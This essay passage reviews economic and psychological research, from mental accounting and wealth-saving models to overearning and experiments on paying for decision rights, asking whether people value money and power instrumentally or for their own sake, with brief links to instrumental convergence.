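In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1984) asked 200 people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket. Only 46% said they would buy another. They asked another 183 people to imagine that they had not yet bought a ticket and had lost a $10 note, and 88% said they would still buy one. In both cases the person is $10 poorer and must decide whether to spend another $10 to see the play, so someone who cared only about the play and the money would give the same answer. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people count the lost ticket as part of the cost of the play, which then seems to be $20, but don't count the lost note towards any particular purchase.

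The same habit affects how hard people work to save money. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, then learning that the calculator was $5 cheaper at a branch 20 minutes' drive away. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% said they would make the trip. When the prices were swapped, only 29% said they would, although the total bill and the saving were the same.

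Kahneman and Tversky allowed that these answers might not be mistakes. Paying twice for the same ticket may be more annoying than losing cash, and it can be reasonable to avoid that annoyance. But when the same people answered both theatre questions, those who considered the lost cash first were more willing to replace the lost ticket. Considering the lost ticket first did not make people less willing to buy one after losing cash. So some people decided, on reflection, that losing a ticket was the same as losing the money it cost.

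These findings have held up fairly well. Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026), in *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, tested 5,589 people and found the expected effect in 133 of 147 tests. The effects may be weaker in poorer countries, perhaps because people with less money have more practice at weighing one use of it against another.

A smaller project had more mixed results. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman gave 17 problems from one of Thaler's reviews to Americans online, with about 500 answering each. They found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for the other three, according to *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers 2025). One of the failures involved driving 20 minutes to save $5. Li and Feldman thought the drive itself might now cost more than $5. If so, people were considering the cost of the trip,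 as anyone who treats money as a means should.

Inflation also matters for the theatre problem. Miccoli and Reips (2025), in *Exact Versus Conceptual Replication*, reran it online and found only a small effect at the original $10. When they raised the price and the loss to €40, the effect was closer to the size Kahneman and Tversky had found.

People spend no real money on imaginary tickets, so experiments with real incentives are better evidence. In *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption*, Abeler and Marklein (2017) attached a label to part of people's budgets and found that many changed what they consumed to match it, especially people with lower cognitive ability. In a master's thesis, Verhoef (2010) objects that the field experiment took place in a wine restaurant, whose customers are unusual, and that the laboratory experiment excluded economists. Both choices could make the effect look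 larger than it is in the general population.

People can also keep a label on money after the purchase is refunded. According to *Refund Psychology* (2024), people who get a refund and don't need to replace the item are more likely to spend that money on a treat than other money, probably because they already counted it as spending money when they first paid.

### Petrol

Petrol is a good product for testing fungibility outside the laboratory because it comes in grades whose prices rise and fall together. Suppose a driver with $100 can fill the tank with regular for $30 or premium for $33, leaving $70 or $67 for everything else. If both prices rise by $10, the driver will have $60 or $57 left. The driver will have the same amounts left if prices don't change but they lose $10 before filling up. Someone who treats money as fungible will therefore respond to a price rise as they would to an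 equal loss of income.

In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) compared how households respond to higher petrol prices and to lower income, using 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 American households between 2006 and 2009. From January to June 2008 the price rose from $2.98 to $4.10 a gallon, which cost a typical household about $1,313 a year. The share of purchases that were regular petrol rose from 80.2% to 81.6%. Poorer households choose regular only slightly more often than richer ones, and that difference implied that losing $1,313 of income would raise the share by just 0.02 percentage points. A household would have had to lose almost $100,000 of income to account for the actual rise. In their main model, households responded 15 times as strongly to a rise in petrol prices as to an equivalent fall in income.

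Later that year, the financial crisis cut both incomes and petrol prices. Households switched towards premium petrol, although having less money should have led them to buy more regular.

Hastings and Shapiro tested whether higher petrol prices simply make people feel poor by looking at milk and orange juice, where richer households tend to buy more expensive brands. When petrol prices rose, households acted much poorer when buying petrol, but the same households did not switch to cheaper brands of milk or orange juice. Hastings and Shapiro then compared three psychological explanations. The best fit was that households try to keep their petrol spending near its usual level, although versions of the other two fitted almost as well once some assumptions were relaxed.

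If households were switching to cheaper grades to offset higher petrol prices, they recovered only about 0.2 cents of every extra dollar that petrol cost them. The switch also did little harm, since most modern cars run well on regular. Hastings and Shapiro estimated that treating petrol money like any other money would have changed 0.6% of purchases, though about 61% of households would have made at least one different choice.

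### Food

Food benefits involve much more money. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives poor households a monthly sum that they can spend only on groceries. Most of these households already spend more than that on food, so the benefit is worth as much to them as cash, and they should spend it as they would spend cash. For example, a household that spends $400 a month on groceries and receives $200 in benefits can keep buying the same food and use the $200 it saves for rent.

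Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, found that households spend food benefits differently from cash. Their data were purchase records from nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain between 2006 and 2012. After joining SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, households spent about $110 a month more on eligible food, or 50 to 60 cents for each dollar of benefits. Poor households usually spend no more than about 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash on food.

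People often join the programme when they lose a job or have a child, which could change their food spending anyway. Hastings and Shapiro therefore also looked at households leaving the programme, which often happens at multiples of six months because recipients have to renew their eligibility, and at benefit increases that Congress passed in 2008 and 2009. Both gave similar answers. People on benefits may also move more of their shopping to this chain, but to explain the result, the chain's share of their food spending would have had to rise by about 15 percentage points, and survey data suggested a rise of about one.

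The comparison with cash is a little weaker. Hastings and Shapiro estimated the effect of cash on food spending partly from how these households responded when petrol prices changed how much money they had left, and their own earlier work suggests that people don't treat petrol money like other money. However, other researchers have estimated this effect for poor households in several different ways, and their figures range from 3 to 17 cents per dollar, still far below 50 cents.

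Older experiments that replaced food benefits with cash had less consistent results. Food spending did not change when Puerto Rico switched to cash, and two research teams drew opposite conclusions from the same pair of randomised trials. Newer evidence is closer to Hastings and Shapiro's. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises a study that also found that households spent about half of each extra dollar, in this case from COVID-19 emergency benefits, on additional food.

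The households don't seem to respond this way because they are new to the programme. Those who had left and rejoined responded about as strongly as those joining for the first time. In interviews at a food pantry, people often said they would use extra benefits differently from extra cash. Recipients also made less effort to save money on groceries, using fewer coupons or buying fewer own-brand products, but only for items the benefits covered.

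### Why keep separate budgets?

People may label money in order to control themselves. In 1981 Thaler and the economist Hersh Shefrin compared a person to a firm with a far-sighted planner and a series of doers who each care only about the present. The planner can't supervise every purchase, so it helps to have rules that are easy to check. Suppose a woman has $300 left for the month and needs $200 of it for food. If she thinks of it as one sum, every $15 takeaway looks affordable, and she may notice the problem only after the eighth, when she has $180. If she labels $100 as money for treats and doesn't treat the rest as interchangeable with it, she will stop after the sixth and still have enough for food.

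Another explanation is that thinking takes effort. Zhang and Sussman (2018), in *Perspectives on Mental Accounting*, point out that without categories, someone deciding what to spend on dinner would have to consider all their present and future wealth, their debts and every other use for the money. Botond Kőszegi and Filip Matějka showed in 2020 that a person with limited attention can do best by setting a fixed budget for a group of products that can replace one another, such as cinema tickets and concerts. They then rarely have to decide how much to spend on going out, and each week they only choose between the film and the band.

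In both explanations, people keep budgets because doing so serves their other goals better than constant recalculation would. The findings about cognitive ability and reflection fit limited attention better than self-control, because people who find calculation easy should need labels less, and thinking about a lost $10 note made the equivalence easier to see. Self-control better explains why people who have received food benefits for years still treat them as food money. Impatience alone doesn't explain this, because the benefits are smaller than what households would spend on food anyway, so the label itself must also affect spending.

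Neither explanation justifies every case. The man with tennis elbow gains nothing by playing, unless his general refusal to waste money also stops him from joining clubs he will never use. Someone who pays 20% interest on a credit card to protect a holiday fund is paying a lot for self-control, but this may be worthwhile if they would otherwise spend the fund and run up the debt again.

### What labels cost

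Money is less useful to a person who labels it for one purpose and never spends it on anything else. If the woman who might need either medicine or a train ticket labelled her cash as travel money and stuck to that, she would buy the ticket even when she was ill. The cash would then be worth 6 to her instead of 10, the same as a ticket bought in advance.

Real labels are less strict than this. Nearly half of the people who lost the imaginary ticket would have bought another, and SNAP households moved 40 to 50 cents of each dollar of benefits to other uses by spending less of their own cash on food. The cost can still be considerable. If a household receives $200 a month in benefits and spends $110 of it on extra food, but would have spent only $20 of the same amount in cash that way, the label has shifted $90 to food. The household loses less than $90, since it gets the food, but a family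 behind on its rent might have been better off with the cash.

People come closer to treating money as interchangeable in deciding how much to spend in total. Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices*, studied the sharp fall in petrol prices in 2014 and found that people spent roughly an extra dollar for each dollar they saved on petrol. That is about what economists would expect after any lasting rise in income. People may have bought a little more premium petrol, but they did not keep the savings in a mental account for petrol.

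Violations of fungibility also don't suggest that people want money for its own sake, since a miser who loved dollars as such would have no more reason than a careful planner to treat petrol money differently from food money. The people in these studies depart from the textbook in how they allocate money, but they still want it, so the prediction that people with different aims will seek money holds. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that people want money because they have compared all its possible uses and put each dollar where it does most good. Predicting how a person will use an extra $100 requires knowing where it came from and what the person calls it.

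## Do some people want wealth for its own sake?

People who keep separate budgets for petrol and food still want money so they can spend it. But a miser seems to want the money itself, and perhaps so does a billionaire who keeps working. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought people could come to want money for its own sake, even though they first want it only as a means to other things.

### How a means can become an end

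In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill wrote that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", since it is worth only what it will buy. But people learn to associate it with everything it has helped them get, and in time they may want it for itself. He noted that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade. Having money makes such a person happy and failing to get it makes them unhappy, so Mill counted it as part of their happiness. He thought the same of power and fame, except that these also seem to give some pleasure directly, which money doesn't.

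Mill distinguished this from habit, since a miser still takes pleasure in having the money.

Mill relied on observing himself and other people, so his account makes the change plausible without showing how common it is. If he was right, people come to love money for itself because it is useful for many different ends. It would also mean that people don't protect their final goals very well, since Mill's miser gains a new final goal from something that was only a means. Bostrom expected intelligent agents to keep their final goals unchanged.

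### Why the rich save so much

Households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of them. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, the economist Christopher Carroll (2000) argued that the richest people's saving can't be explained if they want wealth only so that they or their heirs can spend it.

Carroll started with the life-cycle model, in which people save while they work to pay for their later years. Three other economists had built a version with realistic uncertainty, and it produced roughly the right average wealth for American households. Carroll found that it gave the typical household too much wealth and the richest 1% far too little, and that these errors cancelled out in the average. When he made the simulated people more patient, those at the top saved more, but still far less than the real rich.

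The model also does poorly at explaining saving in old age. People who save only for themselves should be running down their wealth fairly quickly by about 80, but the richest 1% showed no noticeable decline. They also made little use of annuities, which pay an income for life in return for a lump sum. The average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, including Social Security, or in its home, compared with 10% for the richest 1%.

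Carroll did not think the annuity figures were conclusive. Even a small chance of a very expensive illness is a reason to keep money at hand, because insurance may not cover every treatment and an annuity can't pay a sudden bill. This could explain much of the saving by someone with $2 million, but hardly that of someone with $2 billion.

Leaving money to their children doesn't seem to be the main reason the rich save. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest 1% named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. In a three-hour discussion about saving, eight wealthy people never mentioned it. People without children also seemed to hold on to their money. Essentially none of the wealthy elderly people without children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with 23% of those with children. The surveys included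 few such people, though, and some of the parents' spending may have been gifts to their children.

Carroll also used tax records of Americans who died in 1982. Among those whose estates owed tax, people without children had been about as rich on average as people with children. The comparison leaves out anyone who had spent or given away enough to escape the tax, which weakens the evidence. Another study found that about 80% of parents left roughly equal amounts to each child, although a parent concerned with the children's welfare should leave more to the poorer ones. This suggests that most parents don't plan carefully for their heirs' needs, though they may still like to leave them something.

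### Putting wealth in the utility function

Carroll's solution was to let people get utility from wealth they never spend. In his simplest version, a person has lifetime wealth *w*, spends *c* and keeps the rest, *x* = *w* − *c*. They choose *c* to make *u*(*c*) + *v*(*x*) as large as possible, where

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−*ρ*) / (1−*ρ*) and *v*(*x*) = (*x* + *γ*)^(1−*α*) / (1−*α*).

The number *ρ* sets how quickly the value of extra spending falls as a person spends more, and *α* does the same for extra wealth. Carroll assumed that *ρ* is larger than *α*, so the value of extra spending falls faster. The positive number *γ* limits the value of the first unit of saved wealth, so a poor person does better to spend the money.

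In Carroll's example, *ρ* is 2 and both *α* and *γ* are 1, so one more unit of spending is worth 1/*c*² and one more unit of saved wealth is worth 1/(1 + *x*). A person with a wealth of 0.5 who spends it all values another unit of spending at 4 and the first unit of saved wealth at only 1, so they save nothing. People with a wealth above 1 divide it so that the two values are equal, which means *c*² = *w* − *c* + 1. This gives the following results.

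| Lifetime wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Everyone in the table has the same tastes. The richest person keeps 91% only because they have already bought the things they most wanted, so even a mild liking for wealth now outweighs the appeal of further spending. Carroll pointed out that Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, would have had to spend over $10 million a day just to stop getting richer, assuming a 10% return. He would have had to spend it on things that don't last, because a house or a painting is still wealth.

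Carroll concluded that most people would probably save like the rich if they had as much money. But most people in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey wanted no more than $10 million, whereas a person with Carroll's utility function would always choose the bigger prize. People's tastes for wealth may differ more than he assumed.

### Wealth as a means to power or status

An economist can explain any behaviour by adding a taste for it to the utility function. Carroll acknowledged this problem and looked for support in what rich people have said about money. They gave different reasons for wanting it. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called it a way of keeping score, and Cornelius Vanderbilt warned that giving away surplus money means giving away control. Andrew Carnegie promised himself to retire at a certain level of wealth but kept going, and gave away over 90% of his fortune before he died.

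Carroll did not claim that all of these people wanted wealth for its own sake. Some may have kept it for the power or social status it brings, or to pay for a foundation later, and for them wealth would still be a means to something else. Carroll argued that this difference hardly matters for a model of saving, because each motive gives people a similar reason to keep money they could have spent.

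Whether some people want wealth for its own sake matters a great deal for instrumental convergence, but data on saving can't settle it. A banker who loves wealth itself and a banker who wants only the influence it buys will save the same amount at every level of income if any given fortune satisfies them equally. Telling them apart would require a change in what money can buy. If a new law stopped the rich from funding politicians, the second banker should save less and the first should save as much as before.

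Later models have the same limitation. Francis's *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit* (2007) added a taste for wealth to a standard life-cycle model and reproduced the concentration of wealth in the United States, where the richest 1% of households own about a third of the wealth but receive less than 10% of income. Francis noted that the same formula can represent a wish to leave an inheritance, so the share of wealth that Borella and colleagues attribute to that wish may include some money that people just liked having. Luo, Nie and Zou's *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (2021) found that a taste for wealth also improves a model's predictions about interest rates, the extra return on shares and inequality in spending. These results make the taste look less like an assumption invented to explain saving, but they don't show why people want the wealth.

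Gifts provide another kind of evidence. In *Utility from Accumulation*, Kaplow (2009) modelled people who get utility from spending money, giving it away while alive, leaving it at death and holding it. He proved that a stronger taste for holding wealth makes people spend less and give less in every period of their lives, so more of their money passes to others only when they die. This taste could either increase or decrease their use of annuities.

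A desire for wealth itself would help explain some otherwise puzzling behaviour. Rich Americans could avoid a lot of estate tax by giving money to their children earlier, when the children may also need it more, but they give surprisingly little in this way. Many also leave money to charity at death, although giving it during their lifetime would have reduced their income tax and let them see the results. People who wanted only to benefit their heirs or a charity should give sooner. But people may also hold on to money to keep control over their family or to prepare for medical bills, so Kaplow's evidence against a pure wish to give is stronger than his evidence for a love of wealth. He also allowed that the pleasure of holding wealth might come from peace of mind, a sense of success, status or power, or that people might only behave as if they enjoyed it, out of habit.

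Kaplow also explained that people who want wealth for its own sake may hold a large part of all savings even if they are rare, because they save more than others and probably work harder.

### Earning more than one can use

*Overearning* (2013), by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which people could not save extra earnings or pass them on. Participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer and could press a button to interrupt it with a short burst of noise like sawing wood. High earners earned a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any away.

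Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment by Hsee and colleagues in which people worked for chocolates. High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, leaving about 60% of what they earned uneaten. Low earners earned 2.5. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired, not until they have enough, and called this mindless accumulation.

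They then replaced the chocolates with jokes, which participants had to read within three minutes. The ideal number was about 6.6, because any more went by too quickly to enjoy. People earned 11.3 jokes on average, but those first asked how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier.

In a third experiment, people were also happier when their earnings were limited, although the limit took away an option. People with and without the limit both ate about seven chocolates, but those without it earned about 15 and those with it earned about 9, according to a summary on the research blog Chuniversiteit. A planner who wants only as many chocolates as they can eat would gain nothing from such a limit.

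These participants probably didn't value the chocolates for their own sake, even though they seem to pass the test of giving up something they want for a thing they can't use. Someone who valued them that way would not lose interest when asked how many they wanted. The effect of the question suggests that most of them hadn't considered this. Some may also have been unsure how hungry they would be, or bored with the music. Hsee doesn't claim that the result applies directly to real life, where work can be enjoyable and money lasts longer than chocolate.

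Later experiments suggest that inattention isn't the whole explanation. *When enough is not enough* (2020) reports that greedier people overearned more, apparently because they cared more about pursuing wealth, not because they minded the work less. Participants overearned less when they repeated the task, but they still overearned. *Mind over money* (2026) reports that reminders of money increased overearning and that an eight-minute meditation weakened this effect.

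Greed in this sense is different from the love of holding wealth that Carroll and Kaplow describe. *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2022) reviews research using a questionnaire with items such as "One can never have too much money", which 1,300 people rated 2.82 out of 5 on average. Most people scored in the middle for greed overall. In a study of about 4,000 Dutch adolescents, greedier ones had more income but also spent more, saved less often and were more often in debt. They seem to have wanted to get things more than to keep money.

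### Money as a tool and money as a drug

In *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley asked why money motivates people so strongly when it is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced an instinct for it. Under their Tool Theory, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. Under their Drug Theory, money also stimulates motives that evolved for other things, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing nourishment. They suggested that these motives are the instincts to trade and to play with objects, and thought that both theories were partly true.

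Much of Lea and Webley's evidence is about people treating money as more than a neutral tool. British people remembered old coins as larger than identical coins with new decimal names. Many people ignore inflation when they judge their income. Young British adults thought money was an unsuitable present for their mothers but found a book token more acceptable, though money is more useful. These are odd psychological effects, but few of them show that anyone wants money for its own sake. Ignoring inflation may be a mistake in arithmetic, and people may avoid giving cash because it makes a gift look like a payment. Miserliness is the clearest case for Drug Theory, but Lea and Webley could cite only limited clinical evidence on it. They classed the pursuit of money for status as a more elaborate use of money as a tool, so many of Carroll's rich savers might be using it that way.

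Lea and Webley admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated version of either the tool theory or the drug theory of money could probably explain all the evidence. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a published reply, makes this a central objection. It argues that the distinction is too loose to be very informative about money, because it is unclear whether even food and sex count as tools or drugs.

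In another reply, published with Lea and Webley's article, the philosopher Joseph Agassi argued that most people want the options money gives them, not money itself. His view is close to Kreps's idea of a preference for flexibility.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie accepted in the same set of replies that money has an emotional value beyond what it buys, but doubted that trade or play explained this value. He argued that pleasures fade if they are always available, so people tie them to events that are rare and hard to bring about. Money makes an especially good prize because it is useful and everyone competes for it. Ainslie knew people who were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the saving justified because they enjoyed winning, but they wouldn't have done it if it hadn't seemed to save them money.

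If Ainslie is right, even the thrill of getting money depends on money being useful, and it should fade once a currency becomes worthless. Lea and Webley report that people do quickly lose interest in a currency that has collapsed, although a few keep some of the old notes. In Latin American and African countries with decades of high inflation, people stopped wanting the local money but remained eager to get dollars.

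## Do people want power for what it brings or for itself?

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people seek power, much as they save against bad luck, because they can't be sure of keeping what they have. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a person's power as their present means to get "some future apparent good". His examples included strength and eloquence, as well as riches, reputation and friends, which help people get more power. In chapter 11 he wrote that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought even people who would be content with moderate power have this desire, because they can't secure what they have without acquiring more.

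On this account, people with very different aims have the same reason to want power, because it is a means to many ends. They also have no obvious point at which to stop seeking it. The workers in Carroll and Kimball's model stop building up savings once their reserve reaches a target. A prince with ambitious neighbours can't set such a target, because how much power he needs depends on how much they have, and they worry about his power too.

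In chapter 13, Hobbes described some people who don't fit this account because they enjoy contemplating their own power in conquest, and pursue conquest further than their safety requires. He thought they force everyone else to seek power too, including people who would happily live within modest bounds. So even a minority who love power for its own sake could give the rest an instrumental reason to want it.

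It is hard to tell from watching politicians or managers whether they want power for what it brings or for itself. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, quote a test that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed in 1938. Someone who wants power as a means enters politics to satisfy another desire, such as passing a particular law. Someone who wants power as an end picks whatever programme is most likely to win. The test identifies politicians who don't care about the programme, but they may still want the salary or the status. Experimenters have therefore tried to create situations in which power brings nothing else.

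### Putting a price on control

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) ran an experiment in which people could keep the right to make a decision that affected both them and a subordinate, or hand that right to the subordinate. They often kept it even when they would have earned more by handing it over. Those in control also put in more effort than was worthwhile, whereas many subordinates put in too little. This makes it hard to tell whether people valued control for itself. They may have kept it because they expected the subordinate to slack, or because they disliked the risk that this would happen.

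*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way around this problem. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) later used the same design in France and Japan.

Participants play in pairs, a principal and an agent, and each prefers a different one of two risky projects. In one version, a successful project pays 220 points to the player who prefers it and 190 to the other, while a failed project pays each of them 100. Before they know who will be in control, both players choose a project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Only the player who ends up in control pays for effort, at a cost of 0.01 times the effort squared.

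The principal also names a minimum effort. The agent gets control if he has chosen at least that much, and otherwise she keeps it. She doesn't know what he has chosen, and her number has no effect on it. Her best strategy is therefore to name the level at which she would be equally happy to keep control or give it up, whatever she expects of him. With a higher number she would sometimes keep control when she would rather give it up, and with a lower one she would sometimes lose it when she would rather keep it.

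Suppose a principal cares only about her average earnings. If she keeps control and chooses effort *E*, she earns 100 + 1.2*E* − 0.01*E*² on average, which peaks at 136 when *E* is 60. If the agent takes control and chooses effort *e* on his own preferred project, she pays nothing for effort and earns 100 + 0.9*e* on average. This also equals 136 when *e* is 40, so she should name 40 as the minimum effort at which she would hand over control. If she names 60 instead, she treats handing over control for an average of 154 as no better than keeping it for 136, which means she is giving up 18 points to stay in charge.

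People may dislike risk or care about what the agent earns, so comparing averages is not enough. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's own choices into two lotteries. One has the payoffs and odds she would face if she kept control, and the other has those she would face if the agent took over at exactly her minimum effort. Both lotteries also pay a second participant, as the projects did. For each lottery, she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of playing. She doesn't know that the lotteries come from her earlier choices, and she has no control over either one.

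If she wanted control only for what it brings, she should value the two lotteries equally, because she has already shown she is indifferent between the two situations. If she values the delegation lottery more, the difference is how much she valued control itself. In the example, the principal who named 60 would state 136 for one lottery and 154 for the other.

In the original Swiss experiment, a large majority of participants valued control beyond its practical benefits. Ferreira and colleagues put the average extra value at 27 points. In their own experiment, it ranged from 19 to 42 points, or roughly 13% to 25% of what the lotteries were worth to participants, depending on the country and the version of the game. Of the 274 principals whose data they analysed, 89% valued the delegation lotteries more than the control lotteries on average.

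One weakness of this design is that the principal has to do a difficult calculation. Some participants may have skipped it and asked the agent to work as hard as they would have themselves. In the example, that rule of thumb gives a minimum of 60, which would look like a taste for control worth 18 points. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the game is abstract and demands a lot of rationality.

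People also give up money for control in a much simpler task. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one. Because overconfidence could lead people to bet on themselves, they also asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise expected earnings. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

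### Freedom from others or power over them

Betting on oneself affects nobody else, whereas a principal who keeps control also decides what happens to the agent. She might want control because she wants autonomy, meaning the freedom to run her own affairs without interference, or because she wants power over someone else. The difference matters for instrumental convergence because a person can have a great deal of autonomy without commanding anyone.

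Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate wanting power for what it brings from wanting it for itself, using a card game with students in Cologne. One player bids up to 100 points for the right to pick one of two cards. The computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least that high, the bidder pays the price and chooses. Otherwise, the other player chooses. In one round, the bidder earns 75 from one card and 25 from the other. The other player's preferences are unrelated to the bidder's, so letting that player choose gives the bidder an even chance of each payoff, worth 50 on average. The right to choose is therefore worth 25, or more to someone who dislikes risk. They measured each person's attitude to risk separately and found that people bid more than the right was worth, even allowing for that attitude. On average, the excess was about a fifth of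 the difference between the better and worse payoffs.

In half of the rounds with a choice of cards, the other player got 70 points whichever card the bidder picked, so winning brought no power over anyone. People bid about as much in these rounds as in similar ones where their choice did affect the other player. In another version, winning the auction automatically gave the bidder the better payoff, and people still overbid by similar amounts. Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that people were mostly paying to keep someone else from deciding their payoff. This motive best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version of the experiment and the assumptions.

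Ferreira and colleagues reached a different answer by varying who would take over from the principal. In one version, it was another person. In another, it was a computer program, so the principal neither faced interference from a person nor had power over one. In the last version, a program decided on behalf of a person who could only wait for the result, so the principal could have power over a person without facing interference from one. Comparing the versions gives an estimate, in points, for each motive.

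| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out one's own decision | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Freedom from another person's decisions | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only the first motive was clearly different from zero. People wanted to carry out their own decisions even when the alternative was a program with no will of its own. Neri and Rommeswinkel always had a human in the other role, so their participants may have disliked leaving the choice to anything outside themselves, rather than just to another person. But that can't fully reconcile the two experiments, because their participants also overbid when they had no decision of their own to carry out.

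Both experiments suggest that power over others adds little to the appeal of control. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from nine studies in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016). People wanted more power when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining influence, reduced their desire for power.

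However, the two experiments offered rather limited power. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders never learned which card the other player wanted, so they couldn't choose to be kind or cruel. Ferreira and colleagues' principals could only change a project's odds of success, and it might fail anyway. People who enjoy power may want to decide exactly what happens to someone.

### Paying to decide what a stranger earns

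Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, let people pay for power over another person's earnings. In the first part of their game, two players each receive $12.30 unless the first player pays a small price, which varies from round to round. If she pays, she can set the other player's earnings anywhere between $0 and $16.30. Her own earnings depend only on whether she pays, so the choice doesn't involve autonomy.

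She might still pay because she cares about the other player. The second part of the game tests for this. Suppose she paid $1, leaving herself $11.30, and gave the other player $16.30. She now chooses between that same outcome and $12.30 each. If she paid out of generosity, she should choose the same outcome again. If she paid because she enjoyed deciding, she has no reason to give up a dollar for an outcome that somebody else has already fixed.

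About 28% of people paid in the first part, often more than a tenth of what they could have earned, but refused to pay for the same outcomes in the second. Another 8% or so seemed to care about both power and the other player's earnings, and 47% cared only about their own earnings. People who cared about the other player nearly always gave the maximum, while those who only enjoyed deciding gave amounts across almost the whole range. The same person might be generous in one round and mean in the next.

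Other versions of Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment are evidence against another explanation, that bored participants paid just to have something to do. When the recipient was a charity, almost nobody showed a taste for power, although participants chose from the same amounts. The taste also nearly disappeared when paying only meant that a computer would set the other player's earnings at random. This may explain why Ferreira and colleagues found so little interest in power.

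In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let participants spend up to $2 on power over another player's earnings. The more they spent, the more they could raise or lower those earnings. If a dollar buys $3 of change in either direction, someone who wants to give the other player an extra $1.50 needs to spend only 50 cents. Participants often bought more power than they used. Many spent as much for the power to change the other player's points, which were worth nothing, as for the power to change that player's earnings. It made no difference whether the other player learned who had decided, so participants don't seem to have been buying recognition.

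Gidseg's participants used their power in different ways. The largest group, 37%, raised the other player's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once. Another 28% never lowered them, and 10% never raised them. The remaining 24% bought power at most once. Personality and background hardly predicted which group a participant fell into.

These participants knew what they were giving up and what they would get, so their choice of useless power is good evidence that they valued it for itself. It is weaker evidence of a lasting desire for power. People in Hsee's experiments also earned more than they could use, but mostly didn't when someone first asked them how much they wanted. Nobody seems to have asked Gidseg's participants what they wanted the spare power for.

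### Small sums and reluctant deciders

Most of these experiments used students, but Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 adults online in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose repeatedly how to divide money between two strangers, until the researchers had found two divisions that the participant liked equally. For example, someone might be indifferent between giving each stranger 2,000 points and giving one 3,000 and the other 1,500. The participant then decided, at various positive and negative prices, whether to pick between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers or let another person pick.

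A participant who likes both divisions equally gains nothing practical from picking one, and gains no status because the choice is private. Even so, 41.4% of the 1,514 people in the main analysis were willing to pay to pick, 39.8% would not pay either way, and 18.8% were willing to pay to avoid picking. The method assumes that people really are indifferent, and anyone who actually preferred one division would have a practical reason to pay. About two-thirds of participants were perfectly consistent in the first stage, so this problem probably affects a minority.

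The sums were tiny. Those who paid for power gave up 8.2% of an endowment worth about £1.67, or 14 pence, and the average across everyone was about 4 pence. But people who paid more were also more favourable to rule by a strong leader or the army, and put less weight on equality when dividing money between strangers. These links remained after Gomez-Martinez and Herz accounted for income, education and personality, so the measure seems to pick up a real difference between people rather than a willingness to spend a few pence on a whim.

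It is much less certain how much that difference matters outside the laboratory. Neri and Rommeswinkel note that Bartling and colleagues found a higher value for control when more money was at stake, so the taste for control doesn't seem to disappear as the sums grow. But even the larger stakes came to only a few euros. An office that also brings a salary, staff and influence over policy could attract the same people even if they had no taste for power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their experiment can't compare the strength of the two motives.

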